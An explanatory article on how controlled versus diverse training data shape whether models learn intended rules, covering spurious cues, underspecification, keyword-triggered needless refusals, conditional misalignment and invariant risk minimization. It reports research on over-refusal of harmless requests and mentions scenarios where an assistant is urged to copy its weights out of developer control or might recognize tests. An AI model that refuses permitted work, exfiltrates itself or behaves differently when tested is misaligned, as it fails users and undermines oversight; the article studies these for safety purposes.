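# Controlled conditions versus diverse data for learning robust intended behavior

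## What controlled and diverse training data are

A machine-learning model learns its behavior from training data, the examples and rewards that its developers collect under particular conditions. People then use the model under other conditions. Developers can prepare for this by controlling the training conditions, keeping them few and well understood so that it is clear what each example teaches. They can also diversify the training conditions to cover more of the conditions in which people will use the model. Either approach can fail on its own. A model trained under narrow conditions may behave as intended only under those conditions, and a model trained on a large, varied collection may learn accidental patterns that come from how the developers assembled the data.

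To train a behavior that holds everywhere, developers must decide which conditions to fix, which to vary, and how to arrange the variation. These choices matter a good deal for safety training, because behaviors such as refusing to help with a crime or reporting honestly on a task that went wrong have to hold in situations that nobody thought to include in the training data.

### Learning from examples and rewards

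Most current AI systems use neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called its weight. Training sets these weights, so no programmer writes the rule that the network ends up following. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the network repeatedly produces outputs during training, and when an output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it.

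Large language models go through several rounds of training. In pretraining, the model learns by predicting what comes next in an enormous and varied body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

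The training distribution is the mix of situations behind this data and how often each one occurs. For an assistant, it includes topics and languages, but also things developers may never have thought of as choices, such as how long conversations run, how polite users are, and whether the assistant can search the web. In reinforcement learning, the mix depends partly on the model, since its earlier actions affect which situation comes next. Plain pooled training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), combines all the examples and minimizes the average error, so a situation that makes up a thousandth of the data gets a thousandth of the weight.

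### Tests on held-out data

Developers usually check a model by splitting their data at random, training on one part and testing on the other, so both parts come from the same distribution. A good score on the held-out part shows that the model didn't merely memorize the training examples but learned something that carries over to new ones, though it doesn't show which rule the model learned.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. At least three rules therefore fit the training pictures: judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels. If the test pictures come from a random split of the same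 data, they share this arrangement, so all three rules work on them too. The network had learned position, and it did no better than guessing on pictures where position no longer predicted the category.

The intended rule is the behavior the trainers want, stated so that it applies in every situation. Here, that rule is to go by shape. Position is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in general. The counterpart in reinforcement learning is a proxy goal. Pursuing it earns nearly the same reward as pursuing the intended goal in training, but the two goals diverge elsewhere. Animals are also prone to relying on spurious cues. Geirhos and colleagues recount a story from a personal communication about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in wall color, which was surprising because rats have crude color vision. In the story,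 the rats turned out to be using the smell of the paint.

Suppose a developer teaches an assistant to refuse harmful requests, using refusal data only from short chats in which it has no tools, and then deploys it as an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* contrasts the two settings. A model in a chat interface answers questions, while an agent makes decisions and acts on a user's behalf through tools such as coding environments and email clients. The intended rule is "refuse harmful requests", but the narrower rule "refuse harmful requests in short chats without tools" fits the refusal data equally well. This case is simplified but plausible. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the harmlessness training environments for Anthropic's Claude 4 models were chats without tool calls.

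Held-out chats cannot separate the two rules, because the rules agree on every one of them. Including a few examples on which they disagree helps only a little. If one harmful request in a thousand comes with tools, a held-out test of 10,000 harmful requests contains about ten with tools, and a model that complies with those ten and refuses the rest still scores 99.9%. If half of the harmful requests in deployment come with tools, the same model complies with that half. More generally, when two rules disagree on a fraction ε of the training distribution, their expected held-out scores differ by at most ε, however large the test. The gap in deployment depends on how often the rules disagree there, which held-out data does not measure.

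A better test uses a different environment. An environment, which much of the literature calls a "domain", is the set of conditions under which developers gather data or a model acts, such as a particular hospital, camera angle, game level or chat format. Researchers call data out-of-distribution when it differs from the training data in some way that matters, but the label is of little use unless they specify the difference. In question answering, for example, *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found that datasets used as out-of-distribution tests share many of their shortcuts with the training data, so a model can pass such a test while relying on the shortcuts it was meant to expose.

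Agronomists have a precise version of the underlying point. The statistician R. A. Fisher considered crop trials spread over several farms, where the aim is to predict results on other farms, and Piepho (2026), in *Fisher's Ideas and the Design of Field Experiments*, writes out the mathematics. Leaving differences between seasons aside, the variance of the estimated average yield is

F/m + E/(m × r)

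where m is the number of farms, r the number of plots on each, F the variance between farms and E the variance between plots on the same farm. Extra plots on the same farms shrink only the second term. Take F = 1 and E = 4, with 200 plots to spend. Two farms with 100 plots each give a variance of 0.52; twenty farms with ten plots each give 0.07. In the same way, a thousand more chats are more plots on a farm that the developer already has.

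The comparison is too favorable to machine learning in one respect, because Fisher assumed that the new farms come at random from the same population as the old ones. An agent with access to someone's email is not a random draw from a population of chats, so even a developer who has sampled many kinds of chat cannot rely on such a formula.

### Fixing, crossing and checking

People who recommend "controlled" training data can mean different things. Often they mean holding a factor fixed, which is keeping a condition the same in all the training data, as the developer above did with the chat format. Uniform data is cheaper to produce and easier to review, and it makes it easier to work out why behavior changed between two training runs.

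Animal researchers standardize their experiments for similar reasons, since less variation between animals lets a study detect an effect with fewer of them. *Meta-analysis of variation suggests that embracing variability improves both replicability and generalizability* (Usui, Macleod and colleagues, 2021) describes the drawback, known as the "standardization fallacy". Tighter conditions make the comparison inside a study cleaner, but the result can become peculiar to that laboratory and fail to appear in the next one. Scientists can report their conditions in the paper, but a trained model comes with no similar description of where its behavior stops applying.

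Control can also mean crossing two factors, or pairing every value of one with every value of the other in the same proportions, so that neither predicts the other. For the assistant, the two factors are the kind of request and the setting, and each cell in the table below gives the intended behavior for one combination.

| | Short chat, no tools | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Refuse | Refuse |
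| Harmless request | Help | Help |

Safety training in chat includes both harmful and harmless requests. Ordinary training on coding and office work adds many harmless requests to an agent with tools. Neither includes harmful requests to an agent, so in the combined data the model always helps when tools are present. A harmful request to an agent would be a distinguishing case, which is a training case where the intended rule and a spurious cue or proxy goal call for different behavior.

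Variety alone does not guarantee such cases. A developer could gather half of the data in chats without tools and half with tools, make half of the requests harmful, and still put all the harmful ones in the chats. This data is as varied as crossed data when each factor is counted separately, but the rule "refuse whenever there are no tools" fits every example.

Experimenters call the crossed layout a factorial design, and Walker (1938), in *Factorial Designs in Agricultural Experiments*, recommended it to field researchers partly on the ground that it gives conclusions a "wider inductive basis". Walker thought no amount of experimentation with the other factors held strictly constant could give as wide a basis. Crossed data is both diverse and tightly controlled, since the designer chooses every combination, so "control versus diversity" is a slightly misleading name for the choice developers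 face.

The number of combinations limits how many factors a developer can cross. Ten factors with two values each make 1,024 combinations, and twenty make more than a million. Experimenters reduce the work by running a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations. A developer can also draw each condition at random, independently of the others. This removes the correlation between conditions without covering every combination, but rare combinations may never appear.

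Finally, researchers can control the labels or rewards, meaning the answers and scores that training treats as correct. In one careful example, Kutasov and colleagues built conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. They had Claude draft a response, review the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have), and rewrite the response to fit the constitution. For other data, they used a second model to filter out conversations in which the assistant misbehaved.

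Checking of this kind makes each answer more likely to be right, but it doesn't change which situations the answers cover. Even if experts review every refusal in a set of chats and all of them are correct, the set is still consistent with the rule "refuse only in chats". Checking answers and covering more situations also compete for the same effort, because unfamiliar situations are harder to judge. When Kutasov and colleagues used their usual automatic scorer to select responses for agent scenarios, they suspected that its scores tracked good behavior poorly there.

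### More kinds of decision, or more variation around the same one

"Diverse" is ambiguous too. In *Broadening the training set for alignment*, Seth Herd illustrates this with an example from his time in a lab that built neural networks as models of brain function, a network that learns to recognize forks. The number of tines bears on whether an object is a fork, while the lighting and viewing angle change the picture a great deal without affecting what the object is.

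Herd finds the terms "in distribution" and "out of distribution" too coarse for cases like these, because it matters how far a new case lies from the training data and in which direction. If the training set has forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork falls between familiar examples. A fork with two or six tines lies outside the training range on that one dimension, though everything else about it may be familiar. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a transparent table with a light behind it, is unfamiliar in several ways at once.

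Irrelevant variation and new kinds of decision call for different additions to the data. To vary the lighting, a developer can render the same forks under many lamps and keep the labels. To vary the tines, someone first has to decide whether a two-tined object counts as a fork, then add examples near that boundary. Irrelevant variation therefore tends to take less work to add, because the existing labels still apply. Both additions increase coverage, which is how much of the range of situations met in use the training data represents, but adding a lot of one kind may not improve coverage of the other. For example, ten thousand paraphrases of a request for bomb-making instructions add no information about when an agent should refuse to move money.

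For safety training, Herd proposes adding decisions that ordinary chat data lacks. In one, a user argues convincingly that the assistant must copy its own weights out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the assistant realizes it could probably influence the people around it to run the world in ways nearly everyone would like better. Herd also proposes varying the context, details, length and room for step-by-step reasoning around each decision. Herd acknowledges that there is little direct evidence for this approach so far. A model may also learn to recognize such scenarios as tests.

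Sorting conditions into relevant and irrelevant is harder for language than for photographs of forks. Anyone can list the ways such a photograph might vary, but there is no agreed list for text, and the sorting depends on the intended rule, which the data alone does not settle. Access to tools, for example, matters for some requests and not others. If a user wants help breaking into a neighbor's email account, the assistant should refuse with or without tools, so the developer can use the same answer in both cases. If a user writes "clear out the old customer records", an assistant in a chat can only explain how, but an agent can delete them and should first find out which records the user means. A developer who treats tools as irrelevant will therefore get some labels wrong.

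## How conditions held fixed in training become cues

Correct labels rule out many of the behaviors a model might learn, but they rarely leave just one. The model's architecture, training algorithm and earlier training influence which of the remaining behaviors it learns, because they make some rules easier to learn than others. Researchers call this tendency inductive bias. The network that sorted stars from moons by position was fully connected, so it had separate weights for each pixel. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the picture, could not have learned that shortcut from the same pictures and labels.

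### Equal on held-out data, unequal elsewhere

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. One of their illustrations comes from epidemics. In a standard model of contagion, infections at first grow at the rate

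β − 1/D

where β is the rate of transmission and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β and D separately. If infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits, and so does β = 1.2 with D = 1. In the first epidemic, about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak, and in the second about 1.5%. Counting the early cases more precisely would not help, and the answer that a fitting program returns depends on where its search began.

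Neural networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which determines arbitrary details such as the starting weights. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones.

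The spread among the copies is more informative than the fall. The copies had different weaknesses, so the data did not fully determine which cues a model would rely on, and the arbitrary choice of seed made a difference. The team found the same in medicine, where ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. They also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions agreed with human ratings about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90), but the correlation between their gender associations for professions and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

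Newer speech models show the pattern too. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six training runs that differed only in seed had word error rates within 0.04 points of each other on held-out recordings from the training source. On a different collection of recordings, their error rates differed by up to 8.57 points.

### A keyword that is right 95% of the time

A spurious cue can cause trouble even if it matches the intended rule imperfectly. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 requests for refusal training, half of them harmful. Under a keyword rule, the model would refuse any request containing a blunt keyword such as "kill" and help with the rest. The table gives three ways the word could be distributed across the requests.

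| Keyword and harmfulness | Harmful, keyword | Harmful, no keyword | Harmless, keyword | Harmless, no keyword | Score of keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 | 95% |
| Fixed | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 50% |
| Crossed | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% |

In the correlated data, the keyword matches harmfulness in 950 cases. Only 50 cases contradict the keyword rule: 25 harmful requests without the word and 25 harmless ones with it, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. If the developer deleted those 50, the keyword rule would fit the remaining data as well as the intended rule does.

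Under the usual classification loss, the best rule that uses only the keyword has about 71% less loss than guessing. The 50 exceptions account for three quarters of the remaining loss, so they still affect training. But the model can reduce the loss on them either by learning what makes a request harmful or by keeping the keyword rule and fitting the exceptions through whatever details happen to distinguish them.

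Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, ran an experiment with almost the same numbers. They counted a feature as simpler if a boundary using that feature alone needs fewer straight pieces to separate the two categories. Their data had one simple feature that predicted the category 95% of the time and many complex features that each predicted it perfectly. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% accuracy on new data. Networks trained with the simple feature as well reached only about 95%, and scrambling the complex features did not change their accuracy. Since these networks still fitted at least 98% of their training examples, they must have fitted many of the exceptions to the simple feature without learning the rule that explained them.

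This preference for simple features is called simplicity bias. In another of the team's datasets, each picture had a handwritten digit stacked on a vehicle, and zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. Networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle, although a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy. The datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that spurious cues in real data tend to be simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later treated the idea more rigorously, though for networks far simpler than a language model.

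Models also pick up cues when the intended feature is just as simple and always right, so simplicity cannot be the whole explanation. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why a model would use a cue it does not need. They studied linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. With enough training, such a classifier approaches the smallest weights that put every example on the correct side of the decision boundary by a set margin.

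In the image data they examined, fitting more examples took larger weights. It is therefore cheaper to let the cue handle the majority and use the intended features mainly for the exceptions. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed to fit all the examples, in both cases without the cue. For the tasks they analyzed, with the margin set to 1 and the cue coded as +1 or −1, the weight w on the cue satisfies

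1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 1/16, then w is at least 1/2. Flipping the cue changes the score by 2w, which is at least 1, enough to cancel the margin of the closest examples. As the correlation disappears, r approaches 1 and the upper bound forces w to zero.

A model can also keep relying on a cue because it hasn't trained long enough. At the first step, the 950 matching cases push the weight on the keyword up and the 50 exceptions push it down, for a net push proportional to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Even when the ideal solution ignores the keyword, the weight gained early fades slowly. Its size relative to the intended features shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of training steps, so its relative size at step 1,000 doesn't halve until about step 1,000,000.

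Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect in neural networks by making two copies of every image, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that conflicted with it. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. The duplicates added no new information, but the network trained on them relied more on the cue. A developer who pads a refusal dataset with near-copies of typical cases could cause the same problem.

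### Keywords and stock phrases in refusal training

Such cues are easy to find in the data used to train language models to refuse requests, because harmful requests are mostly made of harmless words. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed only the harm from harmful training requests. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. Before fine-tuning, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 4% of these cleaned-up requests. After fine-tuning on the harmful requests alone, it refused all the cleaned-up ones. It still refused 71% of them when harmless examples carried four fifths of the weight in training.

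The choice of harmless examples mattered more than their number for preventing needless refusals. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions, which rarely resembled the harmful requests, with 248 harmless requests built from the harmful ones. The model refused 96% of a set of school math problems with the general instructions, but only 1% with the matched requests. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the refusal rate fell from nearly 100% to 59%. The model also became somewhat less safe, failing to refuse 8% of one set of harmful prompts, up from 1.4%.

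In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) manipulated the keyword directly. They fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions plus 256 harmful requests, each answered with an explanation of the danger. For each version of the data, they chose one of five words and added a stock refusal before the explanation only if the request contained that word. This changed about 51 responses per version. They tested the models on 50 harmless requests for each word.

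Pairing the refusal with "shoot" cut the share of harmless "shoot" requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 88% to 72%. Pairing it with any of the other words left that share at 88% or higher. "Drug" and "steal" showed similar drops. The evidence for "kill" and "money" is weaker, because the drop for "kill" was three requests out of 50, and the model answered considerably fewer "money" requests whichever word was paired with the refusal. Even so, about 50 examples were enough to make the model needlessly refuse some harmless requests containing particular words.

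The repeated phrase doesn't have to be a refusal. When Kim and Kim instead began every explanation with "Thank you for asking!", the share of harmless requests answered on one benchmark fell from 71% to 44%. Varying the wording across 15 refusal statements helped only partly, raising the share answered from 39% with the original refusals to 55%.

In some datasets, a cue always appears with the same label. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) counted the labels in WildGuardMix, a dataset for training guard models, which check whether another model's response is harmful. Among the responses to harmful prompts, all 10,651 refusals are labeled "unharmful". A response that opens with an apology and then gives the dangerous instructions anyway would separate the wording of a refusal from harmlessness, but these labels don't train a guard model to check what follows the apology.

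### Factors that never vary

In the "fixed" row of the table, every request contains the keyword, so the word gives no information about the right answer, and training does not reward treating it as a sign of harm. The learned behavior can still come to depend on the word being present, because that dependence causes no errors on this data.

Suppose a developer trains a small linear model only on refusals in chats. The model's refusal score is a baseline b, plus a weight w when the chat format is present. Fitting the data requires a score of 3, which corresponds to a 95% chance of refusing, so any b and w that add up to 3 fit equally well. If both start at zero, the standard algorithm increases them in equal steps until each is 1.5. When the model then acts as an agent without the chat format, its score drops to 1.5 and its chance of refusing drops to 82%. The chat format has become a cue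 for refusing, even though no training example linked it to refusing rather than helping.

Nagarajan and colleagues found a similar effect in images. They added a line to every training image, regardless of its category, and made the line brighter at test time, as a camera fault might. Accuracy fell by at least 27%.

In language models, the fixed factor that becomes a cue can be the framing of a request. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for a class. The GPT-4.1 versions gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but gave more to some of the same questions when these had a similar classroom framing. The GPT-4o versions, trained on data with the same framing, showed no comparable increase.

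A model can also make the reverse error and carry a behavior into contexts where it is wrong. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training answer was appropriate in its context, but the tests used a different context where the same behavior was wrong. On gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before fine-tuning to 29.2–51.1% after. Neither checking each answer nor adding more examples from the same context would have revealed the problem. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit: if environments do not differ in how they shift the spurious features, the intended rule can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data.

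### Factors crossed with the answer

Crossed data also doesn't push the keyword's weight in either direction at first, since 500 cases favor each direction. But with crossed data, relying on the keyword raises the loss. Suppose a model already judges harmfulness correctly and then gives the keyword some weight. Its scores improve on half of the cases and worsen by the same amount on the other half. Under the usual loss, the worse scores add more than the better scores subtract. Training therefore pushes the weight back toward zero, which doesn't happen when the keyword never varies.

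Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, state that shortcuts arise when factors that matter for the task are statistically dependent in training on factors that do not. They fine-tuned a robot model on one instruction filmed from one viewpoint and a second instruction filmed from another. When the robot received the second instruction with the camera at the first viewpoint, it carried out the first instruction. Crossing instructions with viewpoints would have meant also recording each instruction from the other viewpoint.

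But a developer can only cross the factors they have noticed. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most of a set of cat and dog pictures blue and the rest green, regardless of the animal. When they tinted all the test pictures green, accuracy fell by at least 20%. They traced the drop to a correlation, invisible to the eye, between the animal and part of the difference between two color channels. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that simplicity bias can disadvantage some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because some groups are more complex for the model than others.

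### When pretraining favors the intended rule

Many of these experiments used small networks that started with no knowledge of the task. A large language model has already been trained on many sentences that use "kill" about computer programs, weeds and time. It may represent harmfulness so well that the intended rule is the easier one to learn. A bias toward simple rules would then help the developer.

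Some evidence supports this. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied alarming words and actual harmfulness independently in test prompts and found that harmfulness affected models' refusals much more. Pretraining also helped with images. D'Amour and colleagues tested 30 versions of a classifier larger than ResNet-50, pretrained on about 300 million images. Their accuracy on pixelated photographs averaged 55.5%, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50.

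Higher average scores did not remove the ambiguity. The 30 versions' scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast. In language models, Kim and Kim found that training on stock refusals still caused needless refusals in models with around 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Llama-3.1-70B answered 75% of one set of harmless requests after training on explanations alone, but 50% when the explanations followed a stock refusal.

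Chance can affect which preferences pretraining instills. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes 278 models that differed only in their pretraining seeds and reached similar pretraining loss. After the same fine-tuning, their accuracy on out-of-distribution cases ranged from 7% to 50%. The models that never generalized fitted the fine-tuning task as well as those that did. For most of the pretrained models tested, changing the fine-tuning seed made much less difference.

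One could test the reply directly by fine-tuning several pretrained models on the 1,000 refusal cases with 0, 50 or 500 exceptions, then testing each on all four combinations of keyword and harmfulness. If pretraining already favors the intended rule, a model that saw no exceptions should handle them about as well as one that saw 500, and this should hold across pretraining seeds. Testing the models before fine-tuning as well would show whether they already had the preference. A keyword is a fairly easy case, because ordinary text contains many harmless uses of it. Access to tools would be harder, because ordinary text contains far fewer examples of an assistant deciding whether to carry out a harmful request. The share of exceptions needed may also differ in other settings, such as reinforcement learning.

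## How differences between environments expose a spurious cue

Suppose the developer with the "kill" problem collects refusal data from two places. Among requests to a general chat assistant, 95% of those containing the word are harmful. On a programming help site, nearly every request containing it is about stopping a stuck process. What makes a request harmful is the same in both places. If the developer records where each example came from, they can distinguish the cue from the intended rule by comparing the two environments, because the keyword's link to the right answer changes between them while harm's link does not.

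Invariant learning searches for rules based on invariances, which are relations that stay the same in every environment. It needs examples labeled by environment, but ordinary data preparation often discards those labels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. This destroyed the information about which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

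### A cue whose strength changes

A small example shows what pooled data can and cannot do. A model has to predict a quantity Y from an intended feature X and a cue S, where

Y = X + N

S = mY + M

X, N and M are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The number m is the strength of the cue, and it depends on the environment. If a linear rule predicts Y as aX + bS, its expected squared error is

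(1 − a − bm)² + (1 − bm)² + b²

When all the training data has m = 1, the best rule gives X and S a weight of 1/2 each and has an error of 0.5, compared with 1 for using X alone. The cue helps because it carries information about N, which X does not. But at m = −1 the same rule has an error of 3.5, worse than the error of 2 from always predicting zero.

| Training data | Weight on X | Weight on S | Error in training | Error at m = −1 |
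|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Half m = 1, half m = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 2.89 |
| 90% m = 1, 10% m = −1 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 2.28 |
| Half m = 1, half m = −1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding an environment with m = 0.5 lowers the cue's weight only from 1/2 to 4/9, because the cue is still useful in both environments. With equal amounts of data at m = 1 and m = −1, the cue points the wrong way as often as the right way, so the best rule ignores it and has an error of 1 in every environment.

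For any mixture of environments, the weight that pooled training gives the cue is

μ / (1 + μ² + 2v)

where μ is the average of m over the training data and v is its variance. Variation in the cue's strength shrinks the weight, but only an average of zero removes it. The number of environments does not appear in the formula. If the developer replaced the environments at 1 and 0.5 with a hundred spread evenly between those values, the weight on the cue would rise slightly, from 0.44 to 0.47, because the variance would be smaller.

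The third row of the table shows the more likely situation in practice, where the developer has found an environment in which the cue reverses but has little data from it. Pooled training then keeps about two thirds of the original weight on the cue. The difference between the environments is as large as in the last row, so a method that compared them directly could still use that difference.

### Comparing environments instead of pooling them

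*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this comparison into a statistical test. Its method, invariant causal prediction, assumes that some set of features predicts Y through the same equation in every environment, with the same error distribution. The direct causes of Y form such a set as long as nothing interferes with Y itself. The method tests, for every possible set of features, whether the best-fitting weights and the errors match across environments. It reports only the features that belong to every set that passes.

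In the worked example with m = 1 and m = 0.5, X alone passes, with a weight of 1 and an error variance of 1 in both environments. X and S together fail, because their best weights are 0.5 and 0.5 in one environment and 0.8 and 0.4 in the other. S alone has the same best weight in both, 2/3, but it fails because its error variance is 2/3 in one and 4/3 in the other. The empty set also passes, since Y has the same distribution in both environments. No feature is in every passing set, so the method rules out the cue but supports no conclusion about X. Reaching one would require an environment that changed X as well.

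The method is deliberately cautious. At a 5% significance level, it has at least a 95% chance of selecting no feature outside the true set, though it may select none at all. In principle, it can identify no features from a single environment, and adding environments can enlarge the set it could identify but never shrink it. Peters and colleagues describe merging two environments as a trade-off, because it gives each test more data but removes a comparison.

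The method cannot handle images or text directly. Thirty features already have more than a billion subsets, and a single pixel is not a cause of anything that a developer wants to predict. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the proposal of Arjovsky and colleagues, instead learns the features. It divides the model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a final rule w, which turns the features into a prediction. The objective is

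minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w

subject to: for every training environment e, w is the final rule with the lowest Rₑ on top of Φ

Here Rₑ is the average error in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. The goal is to find the most accurate model whose final rule, w, could not be improved for any one environment by refitting it to that environment alone. A representation that includes a cue whose strength varies between environments usually fails this condition, because the best weight on the cue varies too.

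Checking the condition exactly would mean solving a second training problem inside the first. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty:

minimize Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Φ now outputs the prediction itself, and w is a single number that multiplies it. The derivative measures how the error in one environment would change if every prediction were scaled up slightly. For the pooled rule with weights 2/3 and 4/9, scaling up would raise the error at m = 1 and lower it at m = 0.5, both at a rate of 4/27. These derivatives cancel in the pooled average, but IRMv1 squares each one before adding them, which produces a penalty. λ sets the weight of that penalty, and λ = 0 gives plain pooled training.

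Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a model that recognized every digit correctly would score 75%. They then colored each digit red or green so that the color did not match the label 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. A model trained on the pooled data scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. A model trained with IRMv1 scored 70.8% and 66.9%, close to the 73.0% test score of a model that saw only gray digits.

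Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the comparison favored IRMv1 in one respect, because the team had chosen its training settings partly by performance in the test environment, which a developer would not have. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with random settings, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test error than pooled training. But a developer who chose the settings from the training environments alone would have selected a model that did worse than always predicting zero.

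### Where the objective fails

IRM can fail even in the worked example. At m = 1 and m = 0.5, the cue alone has the same best weight in both environments, so it satisfies IRM's condition. Its errors of 2/3 and 4/3 add up to 2, the same total as for X alone. Among linear rules, the objective therefore ranks the cue and the intended feature equally. If training selected the cue, the error at m = −1 would be 6, about twice that of the pooled rule. Invariant causal prediction avoids this mistake because it also compares the spread of the errors. Data from a third environment, with any other value of m, would break the tie.

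Kamath and colleagues found a failure that adding more environments does not necessarily fix. They reduced Colored MNIST to two yes-or-no features, digit and color. The digit feature is wrong 10% of the time in every environment, while the color feature is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The table gives half the squared error of three rules. "Strict IRMv1" is the rule that IRMv1 approaches as λ grows without limit.

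| Rule | Color wrong 20% (training) | Color wrong 25% (training) | Color wrong 90% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pooled training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Strict IRMv1 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Full IRM ignores the color, but strict IRMv1 relies on it even more than pooled training does. IRMv1's penalty depends only on whether the predictions have the right overall scale in each environment, so a rule can incur no penalty even if it is overconfident for some combinations of digit and color and underconfident for others, in a different pattern in each environment. Adding any number of environments in which the color is wrong less than 28% of the time does not change the result. Strict IRMv1 selects the right rule only if the color is wrong between 29% and 71% of the time on average, and at 50%, pooled training would ignore the color too.

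This failure is milder than it looks from the numbers, because all three rules make the same yes-or-no predictions and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 did about as well as pooled training. Arjovsky and colleagues had also left open whether some non-invariant rules would escape their penalty.

Finite data adds a separate problem, because chance differences between samples leave almost no useful rule exactly invariant. In one of Kamath and colleagues' examples, the digit feature is wrong 25% of the time in each of three environments, and strict IRMv1 finds the right rule. When they changed the rates slightly, as sampling might, to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, the only rule left was to predict zero. One remedy is to require only approximate invariance, and Kamath and colleagues cite work by Ahuja, Wang and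 others that does this and bounds the number of examples needed. The developer must then decide how much deviation to allow, and there is no established way to choose λ.

### How many environments are enough

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a linear rule that is invariant across the training environments is invariant everywhere if there are more than about

d − r + d/r

sufficiently different environments, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number of independent features in the representation. For images, d runs to thousands. They called the result pessimistic, since two environments had often been enough in their experiments.

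*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives a sharper count of the environments needed, for a model in which every feature has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution around a value that depends on the label. If the spurious cues have dₑ dimensions, IRM finds the intended rule when there are more than dₑ environments. With dₑ or fewer, the rule that scores best on IRM's objective relies on cues.

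Changes in spurious cues can cancel each other out. Suppose one cue has strength 2 in the first environment and 1 in the second, while another has strength 1 and then 2. Each cue varies, but their sum is 3 in both environments, so it looks invariant. A third environment exposes the sum as spurious unless the strengths add up to 3 there too. When there are more cues than environments, some combination of cues always stays constant in this way. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a rule using only such combinations can be more accurate in training than the intended rule.

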